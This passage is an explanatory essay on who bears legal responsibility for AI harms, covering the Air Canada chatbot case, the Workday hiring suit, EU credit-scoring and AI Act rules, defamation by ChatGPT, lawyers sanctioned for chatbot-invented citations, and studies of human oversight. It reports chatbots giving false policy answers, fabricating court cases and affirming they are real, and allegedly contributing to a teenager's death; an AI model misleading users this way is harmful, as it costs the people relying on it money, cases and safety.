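AB 316 prevents defendants from creating a responsibility gap by blaming the machine, but a harm can still go uncompensated. If all three companies had taken reasonable care, the customer would lose her negligence claim and bear the loss herself. Baker Botts contrasts the Californian approach with a Texas law that took effect on the same day and focuses on intentional misconduct.

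### The airline and its chatbot

The barred defence is best known from a Canadian dispute about an airfare. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked the words "bereavement fares" to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought tickets in both directions and applied for the reduction six days after the first purchase. Air Canada refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

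Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. He treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers thought this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". (A news report quoted in the Californian Senate analysis attributes those words to the airline, but they are Rivers's account of what its argument implied.) He called the argument remarkable. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible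 for all the information on its website, whether it was on a static page or came from a chatbot.

That made the chatbot's statement Air Canada's. Rivers also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. On reliance, he saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was more trustworthy than another, or have to check one against the other.

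Rivers awarded the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost, which he calculated as $650.88 in Canadian dollars. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The award seems to be $10 too low, because the two ticket prices in the decision add up to $1,640.36 and Rivers used $1,630.36.

The decision has become more famous than its legal weight warrants. The tribunal's rulings do not bind courts, and in an email reproduced in Daly's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), the legal scholar Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. Air Canada also claimed that its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so Rivers did not decide whether such terms could work. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed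 tools. It may not go even that far, because the chatbot could well have been a pre-programmed tool itself. Air Canada gave no information about how it worked, and Moffatt used it weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### A software vendor as the employer's agent

Air Canada ran its own chatbot. Many companies instead use a supplier's software to make decisions, which raises the question of whether the supplier is legally responsible too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers.

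US law forbids employers to discriminate, and it defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, meaning someone who acts on the employer's behalf. The alleged agent is the company Workday, so the court does not have to decide whether Workday's software is an agent in any sense.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let *Mobley v. Workday* proceed. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not alleged that it found workers for employers. But she found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers handed Workday one of their traditional functions, rejecting applicants or moving them forward, and that its software did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote. She wrote that nothing in the statutes distinguishes between delegating that work to software and delegating it to a person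 who reads résumés.

At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday to consider a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. The employers are not liable for intentional discrimination because they did not intend to discriminate. If the law does not cover the vendor either, nobody is liable. This responsibility gap comes from the definition of "agent", not from machines that learn unpredictably, and a court can close it by reading the word to include the vendor.

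In her order, Lin took Mobley's allegations as true, as courts do at that stage. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed. Disparate impact claims concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, regardless of what the software, or anyone at Workday, was thinking. For instance, if a tool advanced 30% of White applicants and 18% of equally qualified Black applicants, the second rate would be 60% of the first. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 80% as a warning sign.

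The agency theory is weakest on control. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains that an agent in law must be subject to the control of the person it acts for, but employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules or supervise them as they run. Chang answers that the law requires only a right of control, which employers keep because they can switch off features, audit results, override a rejection or cancel the contract. Customers can do some of this with almost any supplier, though, so this answer could make agents of companies that merely sell a database. Chang therefore draws the line by how much weight the vendor's output carries in the decision. In her order, however, Lin counted customers' lack of tight control as a reason to hold the vendor separately liable.

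The two sides dispute how much weight Workday's output carried. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson says that Workday's tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control. Records of how often employers departed from the recommendations would be the best test of that claim.

No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join the age claims, and more than 15,000 did. In March 2026 she ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive, 2026). In June she let most of the California-law claims proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that the screening came from Workday's operations in California, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

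On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group claiming age discrimination and to refuse a wider class action that could cover millions. It argued that each employer sets up the software differently and that nobody has shown that the tools evaluated most of the applications, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026) reports that the hearing is set for 9 March 2027, and that since October a Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

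### When a score is already the decision

An argument similar to Workday's has come up in European law. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a score for how likely a person is to repay. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency how it had worked out her score. The agency described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

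The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions for consent, contracts and specific laws generally come with safeguards, such as the chance to contest the decision before a person. If SCHUFA's account of its role were right, these rules might apply to neither the agency nor the bank, because the agency would only calculate a score and the bank's decision would involve an employee.

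In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The EU court also reasoned that a narrower reading would leave applicants without protection, since the bank usually cannot explain the score and the agency that calculated it would not have to explain it.

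This complicates the earlier hospital example, in which whoever set the alarm threshold seemed to make the decision. A bank that chooses a cut-off score also makes a decision. But if it then follows the score nearly every time, the score determines the outcome in each case, and the court held the score's producer responsible for that. "Draws strongly" is still a vague standard. A bank that refuses 97% of low scorers plainly meets it, but one that refuses 60% after reading each file might not.

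In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. It held that she could demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must let an authority or court weigh its interest against hers.

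### What deployers will owe under the AI Act

The GDPR deals with decisions about individuals. The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, which include screening job applicants and scoring people's credit. It distinguishes between the provider, which is roughly the developer, and the deployer. Under Article 26, a deployer of a high-risk system must:

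- use it according to the provider's instructions;
- give the job of overseeing it to people with the competence, training and authority to do so;
- make sure that the input data under its control suits the system's purpose;
- monitor the system, stop using it if it seems to present a serious risk, and report serious incidents;
- keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them, and a deployer must tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. If Mobley's case arose under the AI Act, the employer would have its own duties and could not leave compliance to its supplier. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it can also take on the provider's duties.

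These rules were due to apply from August 2026. EU legislators have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Authorities will then be able to fine a deployer that breaches Article 26 up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. Article 26 will not by itself entitle an injured person to compensation, so they will have to claim it under another law.

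### Defective software

The new Product Liability Directive is the main candidate for holding developers liable. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt unless it is supplied commercially. Liability is strict, so the injured person must show that a defect in the product caused her damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

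Most people could not prove a defect in a network with billions of parameters, and the directive makes proof easier in two ways. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once a claim looks plausible, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The manufacturer may try to prove the opposite.

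The directive also covers software that changes after its sale. Suppose an AI heating controller learns a new routine over the winter, switches itself off in a frost, and the pipes burst. Under the old rules, the manufacturer could have argued that the controller was sound when it left the factory. That defence now fails if the defect comes from software, updates or missing updates within the manufacturer's control. A court judging the defect must also consider the product's ability to keep learning.

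One defence is close to Matthias and Sparrow's argument about unpredictable machines. A manufacturer can escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge meant that nobody could have discovered the defect. A developer who was surprised by a defect cannot rely on this defence if published research had already described the problem.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination as such, so neither Moffatt nor Mobley could have relied on it.

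Member states have to write the directive into their own law by the same date, with some choices left to them, such as whether to abolish the defence for undiscoverable defects, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025 that would replace the country's product liability act. The deadline matters to claimants because a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private company. If a state misses it, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Where they can't, someone hurt by a chatbot may have to seek damages from the state.

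A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue for negligence. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a defendant's breach of duty had caused an AI system's harmful output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. National law therefore still governs claims that depend on fault, and someone who loses money through a deployer's carelessness may have a much stronger claim in one member state than in another.

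### A false accusation

A chatbot's words can also harm someone who never used it. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights organisation. The summary falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzling the organisation's money. Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, sued OpenAI in Georgia for defamation. In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three independent reasons.

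The first concerned meaning, because a statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as stating facts. ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link he gave it, OpenAI's terms and interface warned of errors, and Riehl had seen material that contradicted the summary. He worked out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false. The judge held that a reasonable reader in those circumstances would not have taken the accusation as fact.

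The second reason was that Walters had not proved fault. He had not shown that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and the judge would not find negligence merely because the company had released a system that could make mistakes. Because she considered him a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility, and he could not. The third reason was that he had suffered no actual damage.

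The court did not need a theory of what ChatGPT meant, because in defamation law a statement's meaning depends on how readers understand it, and fault depends on the publisher's conduct. A company can therefore be liable for a defamatory statement produced by a model with no intentions. This is consistent with the accounts on which a chatbot's text has derived meaning, but it does not require those accounts to be complete. The ruling is a weak guide to later cases because it came from a trial court in one state and the reader had not believed the accusation. If an employer had read the same summary and withdrawn a job offer, Walters would have had a real loss, and OpenAI would have had a much weaker argument about how people read its warnings.

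### Suits over harm to users

Families have sued over chatbots that they say contributed to their children's deaths. The mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs chatbots that play characters. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case go ahead. The judge declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution, and allowed product liability claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas in the conversations. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and several others, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

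In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI in San Francisco over his death, and seven more suits followed in California courts that November. OpenAI denied causing the boy's death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

When California's governor signed AB 316, the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* cited cases of children whom AI had "coaxed" into self-harm. Yet the law may change little in suits over such harm. OpenAI disputed causation and blamed the user's conduct, arguments that AB 316 still allows, and never claimed that ChatGPT had acted by itself. The hard questions are whether a company should have foreseen that a distressed teenager would rely on its product in this way, and whether repeated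 advice to seek help counts as a safeguard if the same system continues the conversation.

### What a warning or an expressed doubt changes

A warning helped OpenAI against Walters, but Air Canada's link to the correct page did not help the airline. The cases are consistent because Riehl knew the answer was unreliable, whereas Moffatt had no reason to doubt an airline's account of its own fares. A warning protects a company mainly by making reliance unreasonable, which is harder to do on a website meant to give customers answers they can use.

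Negligence law also asks whether a warning was precaution enough. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is its cost, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose an airline's chatbot answers 100,000 questions about fares a year and gets 1% wrong, and a quarter of the customers with wrong answers lose $650 by relying on them. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.25 × $650, or $162,500. A notice under every answer that the chatbot can make mistakes might reduce the share who rely on it to a fifth, which leaves a loss of $130,000. If the airline could prevent 90% of that for $50,000 by having the chatbot display the official rule, the notice alone would not be reasonable care.

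A notice under every answer does nothing to separate the bad answers from the good ones, like the 60% confidence that the model stated every time. Doubt expressed mainly on wrong answers would be far more useful. Suppose the chatbot marked 5% of its answers as doubtful, and these contained 80% of its errors. Having staff check those 5,000 answers at $4 each would cost $20,000 and prevent $130,000 of loss in the case without a notice. By Hand's formula, an airline that ignored this signal would be negligent. Better self-assessment by a model would therefore raise the standard its deployer has to meet.

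Recorded confidence figures could become evidence against a deployer. If a log showed that a refund agent had put its chance of being right at 30% and the surrounding program let it act anyway, the deployer would struggle to argue that the error was unforeseeable. A company might therefore be tempted to stop recording such figures. The AI Act's duty to keep logs discourages this, but only for high-risk systems and only for what the system records.

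Under the Product Liability Directive, instructions and warnings help determine what safety people may expect, but a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. Terms of use that disclaim all responsibility for physical injury would have no effect on a claim under the directive.

### Refusing machines legal personhood

Air Canada's argument would have worked only if the law treated a chatbot as a person that could owe money. The European Parliament considered something like this in 2017, when it asked the Commission to look into a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, so that these could make good any damage they caused. In 2020 it said that AI systems did not need legal personality, because harm could nearly always be traced to a person who built, maintained or controlled the system.

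Several US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, which would let a system own property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". North Dakota and Utah followed with similar laws in 2023 and 2024. Being denied personhood doesn't imply lacking a mind, since these laws also exclude dogs, which can certainly suffer. Companies are legal persons even though they feel nothing.

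A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems "nonsentient", bar them from marrying or owning property, and make owners, users and, in some cases, developers responsible for the harm the systems cause. Legislators could assign liability just as well without the declaration, which would not determine whether AI systems are actually sentient.

The practical objection to personhood is that it could let those who profited from developing an AI system avoid liability for the harm it does, as the legal scholar Michael Duffy warns in a quotation in the Californian Senate analysis. A developer could make each agent a separate legal person with $100 in the bank, and the customer in the hardware example would win her case against the chatbot but collect almost nothing. Supporters could reply that the law might require every such agent to carry insurance, but a law can require the same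 insurance of the deployer without making the agent a person, just as many countries require it of car owners.

Commercial law already enforces deals made by software without treating the software as a legal person. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which software can form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. The contract binds the people or companies that use the software. If an AI agent buys 500 chairs instead of 50, its deployer is therefore probably bound by the purchase. The deployer may be able to undo it under the ordinary rules on mistakes, but cannot shift liability to the agent.

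## What users and human overseers answer for

If an AI agent orders 500 chairs by mistake, the order may bind a business even though no employee saw it. More often, a person sees the output before it takes effect. A lawyer signs a brief that a chatbot helped write, or a doctor reads a risk score and decides whether to treat. When the output is wrong, that person is easy to find and often the first blamed. Whether this is fair depends on what the person could have known and done.

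### Lawyers who cited cases that did not exist

In 2023, lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca filed a brief in New York that cited at least six invented court decisions. One of the lawyers had used ChatGPT because his research subscription gave him little access to federal cases. When he asked the chatbot whether one of the decisions was real, it answered yes. When the judge demanded copies, the lawyers handed in texts that ChatGPT had also generated.

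*Mata v. Avianca* was the first well-known case in which lawyers cited decisions that a chatbot had invented. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database maintained by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, records a single penalty of $5,000, for which the two lawyers and their firm were jointly liable. Judge Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because they defended the decisions after others had questioned them. A lawyer in early 2023 might not have known that a chatbot could invent a case, but ignorance was no longer much of an excuse once the airline's lawyers had failed to find the decisions.

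Two English cases produced a fuller statement of the rule. In *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (High Court of Justice, 2025), a barrister in training cited five non-existent cases in a claim for emergency housing. She denied using AI for her research, and the court could not establish where the cases came from. In the other case, a claim for £89.4 million, 18 of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist, and one of the fake decisions was attributed to the judge dealing with the application. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had not checked it.

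The court held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, have a professional duty to check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using them. The judges compared this duty to the one lawyers have when they rely on a trainee's work or an internet search, so the rule predates chatbots. American courts reach the same result through Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law it relies on.

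A tribunal had suggested that users could reduce the danger by telling the tool not to answer if it was unsure. The High Court of Justice disagreed, saying this did not materially reduce the risk. The court may have been too pessimistic about the technology, since such instructions did make GPT-4o abstain more often. But its position is a sensible rule for lawyers, because a model's confidence is only loosely related to whether its answer is right, while searching for a cited case settles whether it exists.

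The court cleared a paralegal at the law centre that had instructed the barrister. The paralegal had repeatedly asked the barrister for copies of the five cases, sent the barrister the council's second letter and followed her supervisor's instructions. The court referred the supervisor to his regulator because he had done too little after receiving a letter stating that the cases did not exist.

### How often it happens and what it costs

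Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the number of decisions in Charlotin's database at about 712 in late December 2025. By 10 October 2026 it was 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Vaquill found that people without a lawyer had relied on the invented material in 885 of the American entries, and lawyers in 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the part of 2026 counted.

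These figures do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without anyone objecting. Part of the increase may come from judges and opponents now looking for fakes. Some entries record only a warning, not a punishment. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries involving lawyers. Where an entry gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, though some of these sums are legal fees, not fines.

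When a lawyer fails to check AI output, a fine can be the smaller part of the damage. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in New York in which 14 of the 60 decisions cited in a brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and he filed more false ones after the judge challenged him. In February 2026 the judge entered judgment without a trial against his client, the defendant, because of briefs the client had not written. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

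Buying a specialist product does not remove the duty. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which research tools that search real legal databases still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Suppose a lawyer puts ten questions to such a tool and each answer independently has a 17% chance of containing an error. The chance that at least one does is

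1 − 0.83^10 = 0.84.

The products have changed since those tests, but a lawyer who knows figures like these cannot reasonably treat an error as a surprise. She knows that one of the answers is probably wrong, though not which one, and she can look up every case. The known-risk argument about developers therefore applies to her too.

### Doctors, consumers and the terms of service

A lawyer can check whether a case exists with a search, which is unusually easy. Even in law, many errors take longer to find. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. To find the misrepresentations and false quotations, a lawyer has to read the decisions.

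A doctor's position is harder because she cannot look up the right diagnosis for her patient in a database. The US Federation of State Medical Boards nevertheless took the same position in 2024 as the English court, that a physician who uses AI remains responsible for the care and must apply her own judgement to its output. In practice, she must be able to give medical reasons for following or rejecting it. She often cannot wait until she is certain, since delay can also harm the patient.

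Doctors may also get more blame for ignoring AI than for agreeing with it. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, US adults acting as jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had found the bleed, 50% if the system had missed it too, and 56% if there was no AI. A doctor who expects jurors to think this way has a reason to defer to the software even when she suspects it is wrong. Telling the jurors how often the system was mistaken made them more lenient toward the radiologist.

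Consumers have no professional duty to check a chatbot's answer. If they rely on it and suffer a loss, their claim depends mostly on whether the reliance was reasonable, as Moffatt's did against the airline. But people who represent themselves in court burden others when they file invented cases, much as lawyers do. Judges usually treat them more gently than lawyers. In Charlotin's entries for late April 2026, such litigants typically received a warning, while many of the lawyers had to pay. That seems fair, because lawyers are trained and paid to check citations.

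In its terms of December 2024, OpenAI requires every user to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. It also forbids using output about a person for decisions on matters such as credit, employment or medical care. In its 2025 consumer terms, Anthropic tells users not to rely on outputs without independently confirming their accuracy. Google, in its 2024 terms, tells users not to rely on its services for medical, legal or financial advice.

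A lawyer can comply with such terms in an afternoon, but someone who asks a chatbot whether her rash is dangerous could confirm the answer only by seeing a doctor, which she may have been trying to avoid or may be unable to afford. She learns from the terms that errors occur, but not whether this answer is one of them. The terms therefore do more to allocate risk between her and the company than to give her the knowledge that would make her responsible.

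### What readers infer from a confident answer

The text of the answer could in principle supply that knowledge. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well it does in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They compared a model's internal confidence with the confidence that readers formed from its words.

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams, and got 55% and 50% right. A small version of GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions and got 63% right. For the exam questions, the researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option. For the trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

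In the first experiment, 122 US adults read questions with the model's explanation in its usual style and estimated the chance that the answer was right, without seeing the model's internal probability. They tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, and their estimates were worse than the internal probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. In an invented example from the paper, a model gives its answer a 46% probability of being right, while a reader puts it at 95%.

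In a second experiment, another 179 people read explanations with three lengths and three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that low-confidence answers opened with doubtful language.

The first gap may be smaller in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' confidence was spread fairly evenly, so participants saw far more wrong answers than users normally do. Someone who expected a chatbot to be right most of the time would have trusted it too much in the study, but perhaps not in everyday use. The choice of questions doesn't explain the effect of length. The models are also old. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so the results describe a consumer better than a lawyer with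 a database.

That consumer only partly meets the knowledge condition for responsibility. She can know that chatbots make mistakes, but she can't easily spot them from the text, and a long, fluent explanation makes her judgement worse. The developer has access to a better signal of them and decides whether to show it, so it is hard to blame her for missing uncertainty that the developer could have displayed.

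### Professionals who follow wrong advice

Expertise helps people catch AI errors, but less than one might hope. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical sources. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 85%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

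The comparison overstates the harm from the bad recommendations, because the second group had good advice on all six cases and some of the gap comes from help the first group didn't get. A third group with no AI advice would have shown how much harm the errors did. Still, the gap should have been small if the trained physicians had recognised the bad recommendations and gone to their usual sources.

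An earlier experiment found even stronger effects. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers were right 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%. By contrast, Emely Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned only 7% of their initially correct judgements. This may be partly because the experts made up their minds before seeing the advice, but the tasks in the two studies differ too much to be sure.

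Relying on AI may also weaken the skills professionals need to notice its errors. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, an employer that introduces such a tool makes its staff less able to supervise it.

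### The person in the loop

Many rules assume that a supervisor can do what these experiments suggest is difficult. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
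- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The article will apply on the same delayed timetable as the deployer's duties. It places no duty on the overseer. The provider has to make oversight possible and the deployer has to appoint someone competent, so on paper the law puts most of the burden on the organisations. The weak point is relying on the overseer's competence, because Qazi's physicians had learned to be critical of AI output and that awareness did not protect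 them well.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described what can happen when such a person fails, examining accidents including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a light suggested that a valve had closed when the valve had only received the signal to close. On the flight, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at that altitude had to take over at once. Public accounts of both accidents focused on human error. Elish compares the operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, except that the operators absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation.

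A few accidents cannot show how often this happens, and the operator is sometimes at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a video on her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but investigators found that the car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact without identifying her as a pedestrian. They also found that Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking during automated driving and cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The driver deserved blame for looking away, but Uber had built a system that relied on one bored person's attention as the last safeguard.

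Ben Green turns this into an argument against the rules themselves in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and argues as follows:

1. The policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do this, because they miss errors and often override the algorithm when it is right.
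3. So the condition provides little protection.
4. It still makes the algorithm look acceptable, and it moves the blame for failures from those who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that its form of oversight works in tests. The public could review the agency's case before the agency used the algorithm.

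Human review can be nominal. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a program that compared diagnoses with approved tests. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna disputed the account. If it is right, doctors signed off on every refusal without having time to read the patient's file.

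### When oversight works

Green's second step is too strong if it means that people can never supervise an algorithm. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about suspected child abuse see a risk score, and for a time a software fault produced wrong scores for some calls. A 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff followed the recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Staff could compare the score with information from the caller and from records, which a reviewer who sees only the score cannot do. This probably mattered more than any vigilance about algorithms.

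Oversight can also work when a system's output directs attention to the right cases. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. In results published in 2025, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the comparison group, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. The radiologists made the final decisions, but the trial doesn't show how often they caught the software's mistakes.

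Usable confidence signals should help in the same way. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours for 240 decisions, or two minutes for each. If a signal reliably picks out the 24 most doubtful, she can spend ten minutes on each of those and still have more than a minute for each of the rest. The second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues supports this, since readers were better at judging answers when the wording reflected the model's confidence. *Metacognition in LLMs* also cites work suggesting that such signals help people decide when to rely on a model. But if a signal tracks a model's readiness to commit more than its accuracy, the reviewer would spend her extra time on the wrong cases, so a deployer has to test the signal first.

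These results count against Green's argument only for deployers who provide such conditions. They are also compatible with his proposal, because a deployer can test its oversight by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Notice, find out, refuse

A user or overseer is responsible to the extent that she can do three things. She must be able to notice that the output may be wrong, which requires a warning sign that someone with her training could recognise. She must be able to check whether it is wrong, which requires a source other than the system and enough time to use it. And she must be able to refuse to act on the output without risking her job. The first two abilities apply the knowledge condition for responsibility to her situation, and the third applies the control condition.

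The entries below are judgements about the cases already described.

| Person | Notice | Find out | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrister who cited five fake cases | Yes, the risks were well known | Yes, with a free search | Yes |
| Paralegal at the law centre | Yes, from the council's letters | Partly, by asking the barrister | Only against her supervisor's instructions |
| Physician given a wrong recommendation | Sometimes | Partly, from other sources and tests | Yes |
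| Insurance doctor with 1.2 seconds | No | No | Formally |
| Consumer with a medical question | Rarely | Only by seeing a doctor | Yes |

Being unable to notice a problem does not always excuse someone for missing it. The Uber driver could not notice the pedestrian because she had stopped watching the road, and a lawyer who files a brief without reading it gives up the chance to catch its errors. They are responsible because of that earlier choice, just as a drunk driver is responsible because he chose to drink. But if the insurance doctor's employer set the pace of her work, the employer is mainly responsible for what she missed.

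Time pressure can leave a person with little chance to check AI output but still able to reject it. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports on a Delaware case in which three lawyers put their names to a brief with AI-generated citations. The local lawyer said he had received it at the last minute, but he took responsibility for the errors. He had little time to check the citations, but he could have declined to file the brief. The judge found that all three had broken the rules of professional conduct and fined only the other two.
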